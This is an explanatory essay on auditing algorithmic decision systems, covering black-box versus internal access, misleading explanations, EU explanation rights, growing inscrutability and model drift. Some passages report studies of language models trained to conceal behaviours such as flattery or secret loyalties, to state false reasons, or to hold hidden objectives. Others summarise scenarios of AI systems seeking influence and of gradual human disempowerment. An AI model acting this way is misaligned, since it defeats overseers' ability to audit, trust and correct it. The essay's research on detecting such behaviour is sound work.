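O'Neil's practice of using all the historical data solves part of this problem, because the auditor can count exactly how often the software flagged each group last year. But the records do not show which flags were mistakes. Someone has to check each case to find out, and few cities can afford to check 20,000 of them.

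Casper and colleagues write that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The calculation above, for example, assumes that the auditor drew the files at random and that future claims will resemble the ones she drew from. Someone who can read a written rule, such as "add 0.2 if the claimant has moved twice in a year", knows what it does to all million combinations. Casper and colleagues hope that researchers will one day be able to say similar things about large neural networks, but they acknowledge that this kind of analysis does not yet scale.

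### When looking inside helps

Experiments published in 2026 suggest that the value of access to a model's internals depends heavily on the question being asked. Such access adds little when measuring differences between groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models and had a program estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. With enough computing power, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because the gap can be calculated from the models' outputs alone. The result supports O'Neil on the question that auditors of benefits and hiring software ask most often.

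Queries can also find faults in individual risk models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on records from a trial of stroke patients and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. For example, one copy treated leg weakness as a good sign. The language model GPT-6 Astra could only submit invented patients and see their predicted risk. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. In an earlier study with simulated networks, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Liu and Yang had found that language models with a calculation tool did as well without the weights as with them.

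The success came with many false leads. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of these were real but small, but 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. Their prompt named the kinds of problem to look for, and a script they wrote for those kinds found all 24 flaws. Neither result shows how well queries would uncover a kind of fault that nobody had thought of.

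Language models trained to conceal their behaviour are a harder test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 language models hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit to these. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used another language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, and needed no access to the target's internals. Tools that read or altered the models' intermediate values raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On harder models this gain disappeared, and tools that had helped on the easier ones often made the agent do worse.

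Other results favour access. In a 2025 exercise that Goyal and colleagues recount, a team with a language model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. The training data may have mattered as much as the weights. Goyal and colleagues also built lie detectors for four language models. Detectors trained on 3,000 conversations without access to the model's internals reached an AUROC of 0.90, while those trained on only 100 conversations with access to one layer of the network reached 0.92. The best detectors reached 0.99, but fell to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. A regulator who relied on the 0.99 figure would badly overestimate how well the detectors work on new kinds of lie.

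Together, these results support deeper access when the auditor suspects manipulation or deception. They give much less reason to look inside the model when the auditor is comparing groups. Goyal and colleagues suggest that more data may serve the auditor better for that purpose, and a company may be more willing to hand it over.

### Explanations that mislead

Changing one input and scoring the file again can fail to show why the software flagged someone, even when the software is very simple. Suppose a rule flags anyone who has missed three appointments or has lived at the same address for less than a year, and the cleaner fits both conditions. The flag stays when the auditor removes only the missed appointments, and it stays when she changes only the address history. She might conclude that neither input matters, when either one is enough to flag the cleaner.

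If the rule flags the cleaner only when she has both missed appointments and moved recently, changing either input removes the flag. The office can then tell her that the missed appointments were the reason, or that the move was. Each statement is true but leaves out half the rule, and the office can pick the one that sounds better.

Some altered files also describe people who could not exist. If an auditor sets "months at the address" to 60 for somebody who arrived in the country last year, the file no longer resembles anything in the model's training data, and the resulting score may mean little. Casper and colleagues report that many methods of this kind fail to identify causes reliably, and that a dishonest company can exploit them to make a harmful decision look harmless.

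A language model can state its reasons in plain sentences, which makes them more persuasive but not more reliable. It produces a reason the same way it produces any other text, and nothing ensures that the reason matches the computation behind the rating. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Pando* by training small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields. Some models used one set of fields to decide and confidently cited entirely different ones as their reasons. An AI agent then had to predict a model's further decisions from ten examples. When the model's stated reasons were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool for looking inside. When the reasons were false or missing, tools that measured how strongly each field pushed the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the other tools gave no reliable help.

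These models learned to mislead because the researchers trained them to. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines errors that arise without such training. For instance, the language model Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts because the names of two parameters, "max" and "min", misled it. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts. Three tools for reading the model's intermediate values did not help an AI agent predict which changes of this kind would affect the model's answers.

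A stated reason therefore needs testing. If a rented language model rates a claim as risky "because of three missed appointments", the office can delete the appointments and run the file 30 times. If the rating hardly changes, either the stated reason is wrong or something else in the file is enough by itself to produce the rating. O'Neil's word "nonsense" is too strong, since the parameter names did cause Gemma's error, but the evidence for that came from the experiment, not from how convincing the explanation sounded.

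### Models simple enough to read

In her 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use models people can read when a decision matters a great deal. An explanation that matched a complicated model in every case could replace the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases.

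The stroke experiment illustrates the difficulty with separate explanations. GPT-6 Astra wrote formulas that imitated the models closely, accounting on average for 97.6 per cent of the variation in their scores. But the typical formula had 128 terms. Liu and Yang describe such a formula as something to test, and say a doctor could not understand it at a glance.

Rudin argues, against a common assumption, that a readable model need not be less accurate when each input already means something to a person, such as age or income. The stroke data support her. Liu and Yang measured how often each model gave a patient who had the bad outcome a higher risk than a patient who did not. For both outcomes they studied, the figure was 79.4 per cent for logistic regression, which adds up a contribution from each input, and for an explainable boosting machine, which fits a curve for each input and for a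 few pairs of inputs. The less readable models did no better, with 79.2 per cent for boosted trees, a type of model like Rotterdam's, and about 79 per cent for neural networks.

This is one dataset, with 25 inputs that doctors chose for their medical relevance. It does not settle the question for free text or images, which have no ready-made list of inputs to read. Still, an office that wants to use a complicated model on ordinary forms should have to show that it gains something from the complexity.

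Readability is also a matter of degree. Across the stroke models and their copies with planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra reported an average of 1.5 problems per run for logistic regression and 22.5 for the explainable boosting machine. Most of the problems it reported for the explainable boosting machine were small jumps in the curves. A doctor can see such jumps and ask someone to smooth them, but only after looking through all the curves.

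A readable model can be wrong for reasons that do not appear in it. If the health score had been a ten-line formula for predicting cost, it would still have underrated the needs of black patients. Reading the formula might have helped a nurse notice the problem sooner, but the hospital could have measured it only by comparing scores with patients' health.

### Explanations inside the organisation

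The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg argues in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019) that the people who design and run a decision process need explanations from each other as much as auditors and claimants do. In large organisations, some people set the goals, others turn the goals into criteria, and others apply the criteria to cases. In the invented city these would be the council, the team that builds the score and the investigators. The council needs to know whether the team's criteria serve its goals, and the investigators need to know what a high score means before they act on it.

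A score that nobody can interpret interferes with all of these exchanges. Strandburg sees particular trouble with unusual cases. Someone who reads a rule about shared addresses can ask what happens to students, lodgers or women in a refuge. It is harder to foresee how a complicated model will treat people unlike those in its training data. The team may learn about the problem only after an investigator has cut a lodger's payment.

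Data scientists and subject experts also find it harder to work together when they can't see inside a model. For example, a data scientist sees that missed appointments predict past fraud findings, but an experienced investigator knows that cleaners on irregular hours miss appointments because their shifts change. If the investigator could see how the model used missed appointments, she could object before launch. O'Neil's kind of audit might reveal the harm, but only after launch.

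Strandburg thinks people can explain much about a system's design and use even when they cannot explain the model itself. Kroll agrees, and wants design records for this purpose. The council can ask what the model predicts, which data the team used and why it chose the threshold. For some decisions those answers may be enough. Strandburg does not conclude that organisations should give up complicated models, but she advises those who set the goals to find out, before they adopt the tool, what information everyone will have.

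### The right to an explanation in EU law

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what she could demand to know under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

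The agency had cited trade secrets and told her little more than that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The information she received even suggested that her credit was good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should get the formula, the values the agency had assigned to her and a year's worth of other scores, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

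The Court of Justice confirmed that people have a right to an explanation when an automated decision significantly affects them. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in terms the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every calculation meets this duty, and the company cannot use its model's complexity as an excuse. The Court added that in a case like this one, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

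Companies also cannot refuse access simply by invoking trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

The judgment does not fully support either side of the debate about access. Black-box auditing of O'Neil's kind cannot satisfy the law alone, because even a thorough comparison of groups would not show why the operator refused the woman. Opening the whole model to her would not satisfy the law either. An authority or a court can examine material she may not see, if it has someone who can understand that material.

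The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so the city that scored the cleaner could argue that it doesn't apply because an investigator made the decision in her case. If the right did apply, the city might tell her that with one missed appointment instead of three, her score would have been 0.76, below the threshold of 0.80. She could reply that the city itself had cancelled two of those appointments, but she still wouldn't know whether missing appointments has anything to do with fraud.

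## The view that systems become inscrutable and people lose agency

A right to an explanation is of little use if nobody in the organisation can give one. Since 1960, a series of authors have argued that organisations are heading towards this situation because their software grows until nobody understands it, they come to depend on it anyway, and correcting it eventually becomes impractical. The argument predates the spread of machine learning, and many of its early examples were hand-written programs whose code anyone with access could in principle have read.

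### Machines that outpace their operators

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues against the belief that a machine will always stay under its makers' control because it can produce only what they put into it. His evidence was IBM's draughts program, which used past games to adjust the weight it gave each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it played markedly better than the man who had programmed it.

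Wiener grants that people may be able to understand any machine eventually, but he worries that they may do so only after it has finished its task, when criticism no longer helps. He compares this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot stand because they get no feedback about their body's position. Operators can likewise have a working off switch but lack the information they need to know when to use it. In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs at maximum output and bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier.

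Something similar could happen at the office that scored the cleaner. During the eight months her appeal took, the software flagged about 670 more claims. If her case revealed a general fault, the office learned of it only after those claims had been flagged.

Wiener argues that when people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure at the outset that the machine has the purpose they really want. A machine that learned to fight from war games might win by the games' scoring rules while sacrificing the country. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of need had a similar fault on a smaller scale.

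The argument that decisions happen too fast for people to check is weaker for a benefits office than for a missile battery. The office chooses when to run the software and could hold every flag for a month while someone checks a sample. Such a delay would defeat the purpose of missile defence but would only make fraud control a little slower.

### Programs without authors

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought by 1972 that Wiener's prediction had come true, for reasons that had little to do with speed. His paper *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) separates programs that rest on a theory from programs that people have patched together until they work. Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, was of the first kind. A user who thought one of its answers was wrong had either found a programming error or disagreed with known mathematics, which she could look up.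 The American military's target selection systems in Vietnam were of the second kind. Teams had built such systems over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time anyone used them.

Weizenbaum argues that when people don't understand a system, organisations make decisions by rules that nobody knows explicitly, and they stop changing those rules because any substantial change may break the system. He mentions that nobody liked the operating systems of certain large computers, but too many people depended on them for anyone to replace them.

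Weizenbaum also thinks that responsibility disappears. When his father settled an argument by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could still read the text, imagine its human author and disagree. A patchwork system has no author in that sense, so people have nobody to disagree with.

Evidence from the half-century since then only partly supports him. IBM's mainframes still run descendants of its 1960s operating system. But most people now use operating systems that did not exist in 1972, because competitors built new ones instead of repairing the old ones. People can therefore switch to another system even when the one they have is hard to correct from within.

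Weizenbaum returned to the subject in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. It quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who says that a programmer who keeps adding fixes he only partly understands loses track of the details and begins to hope, rather than know, that the program will do what he wants. Weizenbaum concluded that people should not give some tasks to computers even if computers could perform them. He did not think the outcome was inevitable, and in the 1972 essay he calls it "thoroughly immoral" for a computer scientist to argue that someone else will build the system anyway.

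His student Ronni Lynne Rosenberg turned these remarks into a master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), on how such systems force people to trust them. An office that cannot follow its software's reasoning has to redo the work by hand or accept the result. Because it bought the software to avoid that work, it accepts the result for lack of a practical alternative, which can look like confidence in the software.

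Rosenberg uses "incomprehensible" to describe a relation between a system and the person who has to deal with it, so an airline's reservation system can be clear to the clerks and baffling to the analyst who must modify it. She also denies that size alone makes a system incomprehensible. MACSYMA, a very large program for solving calculus problems, stayed comprehensible because its users knew the mathematics and could recognise a wrong answer without reading any code. This seriously qualifies Weizenbaum's argument. Clerks cannot check fraud scores in the same way, because there is no accepted theory of who commits benefit fraud that they could compare with a score of 0.83.

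In Rosenberg's account of Bank of America's computerisation in the late 1960s, the designers found that no complete set of rules for its banking existed. Staff had handled unusual customers case by case. The bank had to write rules for the computer, and these replaced personal judgement. Rosenberg counts this as a loss, and for some customers it surely was. But computerisation also made the bank's decisions more explicit. A clerk's informal leniency is hard to inspect, and a customer who did not receive it could not have found out why.

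### The threat of algocracy

Wiener, Weizenbaum and Rosenberg mostly worry that incomprehensible systems will do harm. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argues that such systems can be morally wrong even when they work well. By "algocracy" he means a system of governance in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. He does not use the word as an insult or to imply that computers have seized power.

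Danaher distinguishes two complaints about these systems. The first is that they are hidden, collecting and using people's data without consent, which is a privacy concern. The second is that they are opaque, meaning that human reason cannot follow how they work. A city could fix the first problem by publishing its model and asking for consent, but claimants might still not understand the model. Danaher thinks opacity has received too little attention.

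Danaher's argument concerns legitimacy, the property that gives a public body the right to coerce people. Some philosophers judge a procedure only by its results and others only by how it treats people. Danaher requires a legitimate procedure to meet both standards. Judging by results alone could justify abusing a witness to get accurate testimony, and judging by treatment alone could justify a polite procedure that reliably produces bad decisions.

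Danaher models his argument on the political philosopher David Estlund's objection to "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. The case for epistocracy is that some decisions are better than others and some people are better at finding them, so those people should rule. Estlund objects that authority needs a justification that the people under it can understand and accept. Danaher applies the same objection to software. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it limits both.

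Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse that stores each item wherever there is free shelf space. Books may sit next to kitchenware, and workers need the software to plan their route. They know the system is meant for efficiency, but they can't find anything without it. Danaher fears that governments will adopt systems for equally good reasons, starting with ones that are easy to follow, and end up with public decisions that citizens can't navigate either.

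Danaher thinks citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors a tax system uses to pick out likely evaders, not just know that it does so, though they need not be able to scrutinise every calculation. The EU's Court of Justice later required a similar level of detail when it ruled that companies must explain the procedure and principles they had applied. Danaher sees three obstacles to building systems that meet his standard. Companies and governments protect the systems with secrecy laws, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and each new algorithm joins many others whose combined behaviour produces the result.

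Danaher does not think people should simply resist, either. Data-collecting technology is everywhere and often goes unnoticed, so dismantling it would be hard. It also does a lot of good. Algorithms can help an understaffed tax agency find evaders, and the revenue pays for public services. They might also be fairer than officials with unconscious prejudices, although he notes that programmers can build the same prejudices into the code.

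That leaves accommodation, meaning some way to keep both the algorithms and the participation. Danaher examines four proposals and finds none sufficient alone:

- A law could require human review. If the system is uninterpretable, the reviewer has nothing to review. If only experts can interpret it, citizens and courts must take the experts' word, and algocracy has turned into epistocracy.
- Drugs or implants could improve people's reasoning. Modest improvements might bring ordinary citizens up to the level of experts, but not up to the level of a system that no expert understands.
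- Citizens could record officials as officials record them. Recordings supply evidence of what happened to someone, but do not explain an algorithm.
- Citizens could have algorithms of their own to interpret the government's. Someone else would have to build these, and large organisations would still hold the better data. Danaher adds that the best teams of humans and chess computers were those in which the human deferred to the machine. A still closer merger, of computers with human brains, he regards as speculative, and he doubts that the individual citizen would survive it as a separate agent.

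The last proposal is now partly real, because a claimant can ask a chatbot to explain a letter from the benefits office. The chatbot may help her a great deal with the letter, but it can't tell her how the office computed her score unless the office discloses that. She also has to trust the chatbot's explanation.

Danaher's best hope is to combine laws that restrict governments to systems the most capable people can understand with enhancement that lets everyone else catch up. He is pessimistic about enhancement, with good reason.

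One objection is that citizens already defer to experts. Few people, for example, can follow the models that a central bank uses to set interest rates. Danaher replies that this deference is a compromise that people should overcome if they can, and he warns that the gap between experts and citizens may widen. This reply weakens his case against algorithms in particular. If expert rule already falls short of his standard, an algorithm that experts understand adds little to the problem. The distinctive threat comes from systems that experts cannot follow either, and whether a government uses many of those is a question of fact.

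### How understanding decays

An office can understand its software on the first day and lose that understanding without anyone deciding to. Programmers use the term technical debt for the future work they create by taking a shortcut now. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by David Sculley and colleagues at Google, applies the idea to trained models. Programmers can often change one part of an ordinary program without affecting the rest, but Sculley and colleagues warn that in a trained model, changing anything changes everything. If the benefits office corrects its records of missed appointments and retrains the score, the model may shift weight to other inputs, which would give new scores even to people who never missed an appointment.

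They also warn about stacking patches on a model. Suppose the model scores lodgers 0.10 too high. Retraining it is expensive, so a programmer adds a small second model that subtracts 0.10 for lodgers. Two years later a new team corrects the first model's scores for lodgers, but the patch still subtracts 0.10, so lodgers' final scores are too low. The improvement has made the whole system worse, and the new team may conclude that it is safer to leave the first model alone.

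Other departments can also start using a system's output without telling anyone. If the housing department sorts its inspections by fraud score, a new threshold at the benefits office changes which flats the housing inspectors visit. The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of components. Ten components have 45 possible pairs, while 40 have 780. Someone has to know which pairs interact, even though most never do.

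Sculley and colleagues write from engineering experience and do not measure how fast understanding declines. They also say programmers can reduce the debt by deleting dead code, removing dependencies and writing better tests and documentation. Rosenberg explains that programmers often fail to do this because finding a fault is interesting but restructuring the program afterwards is tedious, and because managers reward a system that runs.

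In a 2019 essay, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain described a different gap, which he called "intellectual debt". It arises when people use an answer that works without knowing why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain its effects, and few patients would have wanted them to wait. Trained models produce many such answers, and Zittrain worries most about one system's unexplained answer becoming another's input. Technical debt usually involves something that somebody once understood, but nobody has ever understood why these answers work, so only research can explain them, not better documentation. Researchers could, for instance, investigate randomly chosen claims to learn whether missed appointments have anything to do with fraud.

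An essay in the online magazine Salon describes how each group of programmers puts its understanding into the code and then leaves, until the organisation has code it "can run but not exactly understand". The organisation mostly loses the reasons behind the code, including the options that people considered and rejected. For example, the benefits office chose its threshold of 0.80 to suit the capacity of its five investigators, but the code contains only the number. If the person who chose it leaves and the office later has three investigators, or ten, her successors may treat 0.80 as a scientific finding about fraud.

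### When AI writes the code and reads it

AI systems now write a lot of new code and can read, test and document code that people wrote long ago, so they could slow the decay or speed it up.

Reading a program now takes much less effort. A new employee can ask a language model where the program uses the threshold and what else would change if she moved it. The model can write a test that runs the old and new versions on last year's 20,000 claims and lists every score that differs, which would have exposed the patch for lodgers at once. An office can now give a machine much of the tedious restructuring that Rosenberg's programmers avoided.

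Writing has become cheaper too, and that can cancel the gain. Suppose a team used to write 2,000 lines of code a week and read all of them carefully. With AI it produces 10,000 lines a week but can still read only 2,000. If *p* is the amount the team produces and *r* the amount it reads with understanding, the understood share of the new code is

$$\frac{r}{p} = \frac{2{,}000}{10{,}000} = 20\%$$

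After a year, the program contains more than 400,000 lines that no employee has read. The outcome depends on whether AI raises *r* as fast as it raises *p*. An office could measure both, and it could also choose to produce less.

Someone who understood the code perfectly would still miss part of what matters. Rosenberg argued that a system includes the people who run it and their beliefs about what it is good for. She was disagreeing with Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, who held that the source text completely defines a system. AI makes the source text easy to read. A language model can report that the threshold is 0.80, and perhaps guess at a reason, but the code does not mention the five investigators.

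AI could also help supply the missing reasons. A programmer has to tell an AI system in words what to build, and if the organisation keeps those requests, it may have a better record than most human teams ever left. The AI system's explanation of why it wrote something is less reliable, and someone would need to test it.

The office also risks replacing one dependence with another. If only an AI system can explain the benefits software, the staff need that system to understand their own decisions, which returns them to Danaher's fourth proposal. They are still better off than Weizenbaum's officials because they can ask two competing models, compare the answers and check both against the 20,000 files. But this only helps if someone on the staff knows enough to notice when both models are wrong.

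### The society-wide version

Some researchers extend the argument from one organisation and its software to whole societies, where people as a group may lose control even if every organisation acts sensibly.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described two such futures in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the slower one, AI makes organisations much better at reaching measurable goals, while progress on goals that are hard to measure falls behind. For example, police forces might find it easier to reduce reported crime than crime itself. The measures serve people well at first. As optimisation gets stronger, the numbers keep improving while the things they were meant to track get worse, and society becomes too complicated for people to understand the failure or agree on a remedy. In the faster scenario, AI systems actively seek influence, which is a separate concern from people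 losing track of a benefits score.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions have served people as well as they have partly because they depend on them. Economies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass them on, so people can put pressure on institutions by withholding these contributions. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and votes and laws may not be enough to make up for that. Changes in one area can also weaken people's control in another, as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the state.

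This argument goes further than Weizenbaum's, because people could lose influence even over institutions whose software they understood perfectly. It also requires a much stronger assumption, that AI will replace people in most of the roles that give them leverage. Pensioners are a possible counterexample, since they supply little labour but still have considerable political power in many democracies. A defender can answer that these states still need nearly everyone else, and that nobody has yet seen how a state treats its citizens when it needs few of them.

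Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, add that competition drives this process. A company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions loses to rivals that let AI decide faster. As AI speeds up decisions, companies need more of it to keep up. Eventually essential services depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would be like switching off the power grid, and people have lost the skills to take over. Armies face the same pressure, since a force without AI would lose to one that has it. People hand over control without deciding to, through a series of steps that each save time or money.

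The passage is a scenario about a page long and offers no measurements. The paper also seems to be part of the process it describes, since elsewhere it calls AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in military command "increasingly essential". A defender could reply that a country cannot opt out alone, which is the paper's point about competition.

Experts disagree about how much weight such scenarios deserve. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning and letting them revise their answers. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among 24 risks when all the experts named their top three concerns, but twentieth when specialists rated the severity of harm over the next five years. A slow process would rank low over five years, and the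 severity scale used measures such as deaths and financial losses, which capture lost agency poorly. The concentration of power ranked much higher. The specialists gave it an 18 per cent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as before, and 11 per cent if they took practical precautions. These figures are opinions, and are better evidence of what informed people fear than of whether the mechanism is real.

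### The argument in five premises

The authors differ in emphasis, but most of what they say about a single system fits into one chain:

1. Organisations keep adding to their decision systems, so the systems grow more complex.
2. As a system grows more complex, the people responsible for it understand less of it.
3. Meanwhile, more people and more other systems come to depend on it.
4. When few people understand a system and many depend on it, correcting it eventually costs more than those in charge will pay.
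5. People who can neither understand a system nor correct it have lost agency over it.

The first four premises are empirical and could be true of one city and false of the next. Researchers could test them by following a sample of systems for ten years, asking staff to predict what the software will do and recording what each repair costs. None of the works that make the argument does this. They offer examples, engineering experience and, in Rosenberg's case, conversations with computer scientists who readily named systems they considered incomprehensible. The fifth premise follows mostly from the definition of agency over a system. The society-wide version depends on a further empirical premise, that anyone who holds back loses out to competitors. Danaher's conclusion depends on the moral premise that people have a right to comprehend the decisions that coerce them.

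Kroll replies to the second premise by claiming that inscrutability is a choice. An organisation can refuse to add a feature it does not understand, or use only models that people can read, as Rudin recommends. MACSYMA and the readable models in the stroke experiment support his claim. This shows that understanding need not fall, but not that organisations will choose to preserve it. The programmer who patches the lodgers' scores, for example, never explicitly decides to make the system inscrutable. The second premise is therefore not true of all complex systems, though it is a plausible prediction about badly managed ones.

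Kroll's aircraft example is also a reply to the second premise. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, yet regulators certify it after engineers have tested the parts separately and together. Certifying an airliner is easier than certifying a fraud score because the physics of flight is well understood and a crash is impossible to overlook, whereas a wrong fraud flag may look like a successful investigation. Certification also sometimes fails, as when American regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding the flight-control software that later played a part in two fatal crashes. Still, the aviation example shows that complexity alone does not mean people have lost control.

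Human institutions pose a harder problem for the argument. Nobody has ever fully understood a ministry or a large bank, and a council governs its welfare department without knowing what each official is thinking. If agency required full understanding, people never had it and cannot be losing it now. Rosenberg takes up part of an answer from Weizenbaum's 1976 book, which is that people can understand one another to some extent because they share formative experiences. A council member can guess why an overworked investigator cuts corners, but she has no such basis for guessing how 500 decision trees will treat an unusual lodger. An official can also refuse an order, testify at an inquiry or lose her job. Still, anyone who gives this answer accepts that partial understanding is enough for agency, and must then specify how much is too little.

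Delegation suggests a test for whether people keep authority. A patient who lets a surgeon operate keeps authority over her own body, even if she knows no anatomy, because she can ask for a second opinion, judge the result to some degree and choose another surgeon next time. More generally, someone who delegates keeps authority as long as she can tell whether the work is good and can take it away without too much difficulty. By this test, the office needs to know its error rates and have a workable alternative, but it doesn't need an explanation of every score. This supports the position of people who trust outcome measurement, provided that someone actually measures the outcomes. It also makes the argument depend mostly on the fourth premise.

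Whether correction becomes too expensive depends on the numbers. Suppose a fault does *h* euros of harm a year and the city expects to use the system for another *T* years. Rebuilding it costs *R*, and the disruption to everyone who depends on it costs *D*. Correction is worthwhile when

$$hT > R + D$$

If the fault does €200,000 of harm a year and the system has five years left, the left side is €1 million. Rebuilding costs €600,000 and disruption €300,000, so the city should repair it. If ten other offices then adopt the score and disruption rises to €1.5 million, the total becomes €2.1 million, and the city keeps the same fault it would once have repaired. AI might cut the cost of rebuilding to €100,000, but the total would still be €1.6 million. Cheaper programming therefore weakens the argument when the main obstacle is rebuilding the code, but does little when it is the disruption to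 others who depend on the system.

The sum also depends on whose losses the city counts. Most of the €200,000 may fall on claimants who lose their payments. If the city itself pays only €50,000 a year, in appeals and compensation, the left side falls to €250,000 and the city would not have repaired the fault even at the start. It would have decided to disregard the claimants' losses, but to outsiders it would look as though it had lost control of its software. A law that made the city compensate claimants in full would change that decision without making the model any easier to understand.

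Some organisations do stop using a system, as Rotterdam did. Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX in 2019 although airlines had built their schedules around it. Rotterdam's decision was fairly easy, because the city could choose people for interviews in other ways. A city that had dismissed its investigators and let software decide every claim would find stopping much harder.

Competition makes it even harder to stop using algorithms, but it affects some organisations more than others. A trading firm that switches off its algorithms may lose its business within weeks, and an army may fear defeat. A welfare office has no competitors for its claimants. It is constrained by a tight budget and a supplier contract, both of which its council can change. The society-wide argument is therefore most convincing for markets and armed forces, and least convincing for the public offices that worried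 Danaher.

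## How long an inspection result stays true

A council needs inspection results that are still true to keep its authority over decisions it has delegated to software. Drift can make accurate figures wrong within months. How soon that happens depends on what changes and whether anybody notices.

### Five causes of expiry

An inspection result can stop being true because the mix of claimants changes. Suppose the software flags 20 per cent of claimants who have moved recently and 2 per cent of everyone else, and a tenth of the claimants in both group A and group B have moved recently. The flag rate is 3.8 per cent in each group, so the auditor finds no gap. Then the city demolishes a housing estate where most tenants belong to group B, and the share of recent movers in that group rises to 30 per cent. The unchanged software now flags 7.4 per cent of group B.

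The applicants can also stay the same while what their data indicates changes. In March, perhaps 30 per cent of people with three missed appointments had made a false claim. Then the city replaces its reminder letters with an app that often fails, and many honest people start missing appointments. By January the figure has fallen to 10 per cent. A file with three missed appointments still gets the same score, so an auditor who tests the software on sample files will get the same result as in March. Only the investigators' findings show that a flag has become weaker evidence.

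The owner may retrain the model, as Rotterdam did every year. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, cite a long-running evaluation of clinical models in which updates sometimes narrowed the gaps between groups, sometimes widened them and sometimes left them unchanged. An office therefore cannot assume that a newer model is fairer.

If the office rents its model, the supplier can replace it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes Google's announcement on 8 October 2026 that requests for its model gemini-3.7-flash would now go to gemini-3.8-flash. Customers whose software used the old name got the new model without changing their code.

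Finally, a system's decisions can shape the data that people later use to retrain or judge it. Suppose one claim in 20 is fraudulent in both the north and the south of a city. By chance, investigators make 60 of their first 100 visits in the north and 40 in the south, and they find three frauds in the north and two in the south. If the office divides next year's visits in proportion to the frauds found, it will repeat the same 60–40 split every year. If it instead sends 80 of the 100 visits to the district with more frauds, it will find four in the north and one in the south, and the north will seem four times as fraudulent. Dividing frauds by visits would expose this feedback loop, because the rate is 5 per cent in both districts. The problem is harder for a bank, because the people it refuses never get the chance to repay, so its records cannot show which refusals were mistakes.

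No single test detects all five kinds of change. An office can detect many changes to the model, whether made by its own staff or a supplier, by scoring a fixed set of test files every week. Those files can't be used to detect a change in the population, which shows up only in current claims. The office needs outcomes, preferably including some from randomly chosen claims, to discover that missed appointments no longer mean what they did or that a feedback loop has formed.

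### The same model a year later

Researchers already knew that rented language models change. A team that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 found that how each model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code had changed substantially. Facchini asked how such changes affect a fairness audit that someone has already relied on.

In the experiment, a language model acted as a venture capital investor. It read a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros to offer. The founders differed only in name, pronouns and university. The names suggested two genders and six origins. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or lower-ranked in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). This gave 216 profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times, making 5,400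 calls per pitch. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using models from five companies and 248,400 calls in total.

The main measure was Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean for elite founders} - \text{mean for other founders}}{\text{standard deviation of the amounts}}$$

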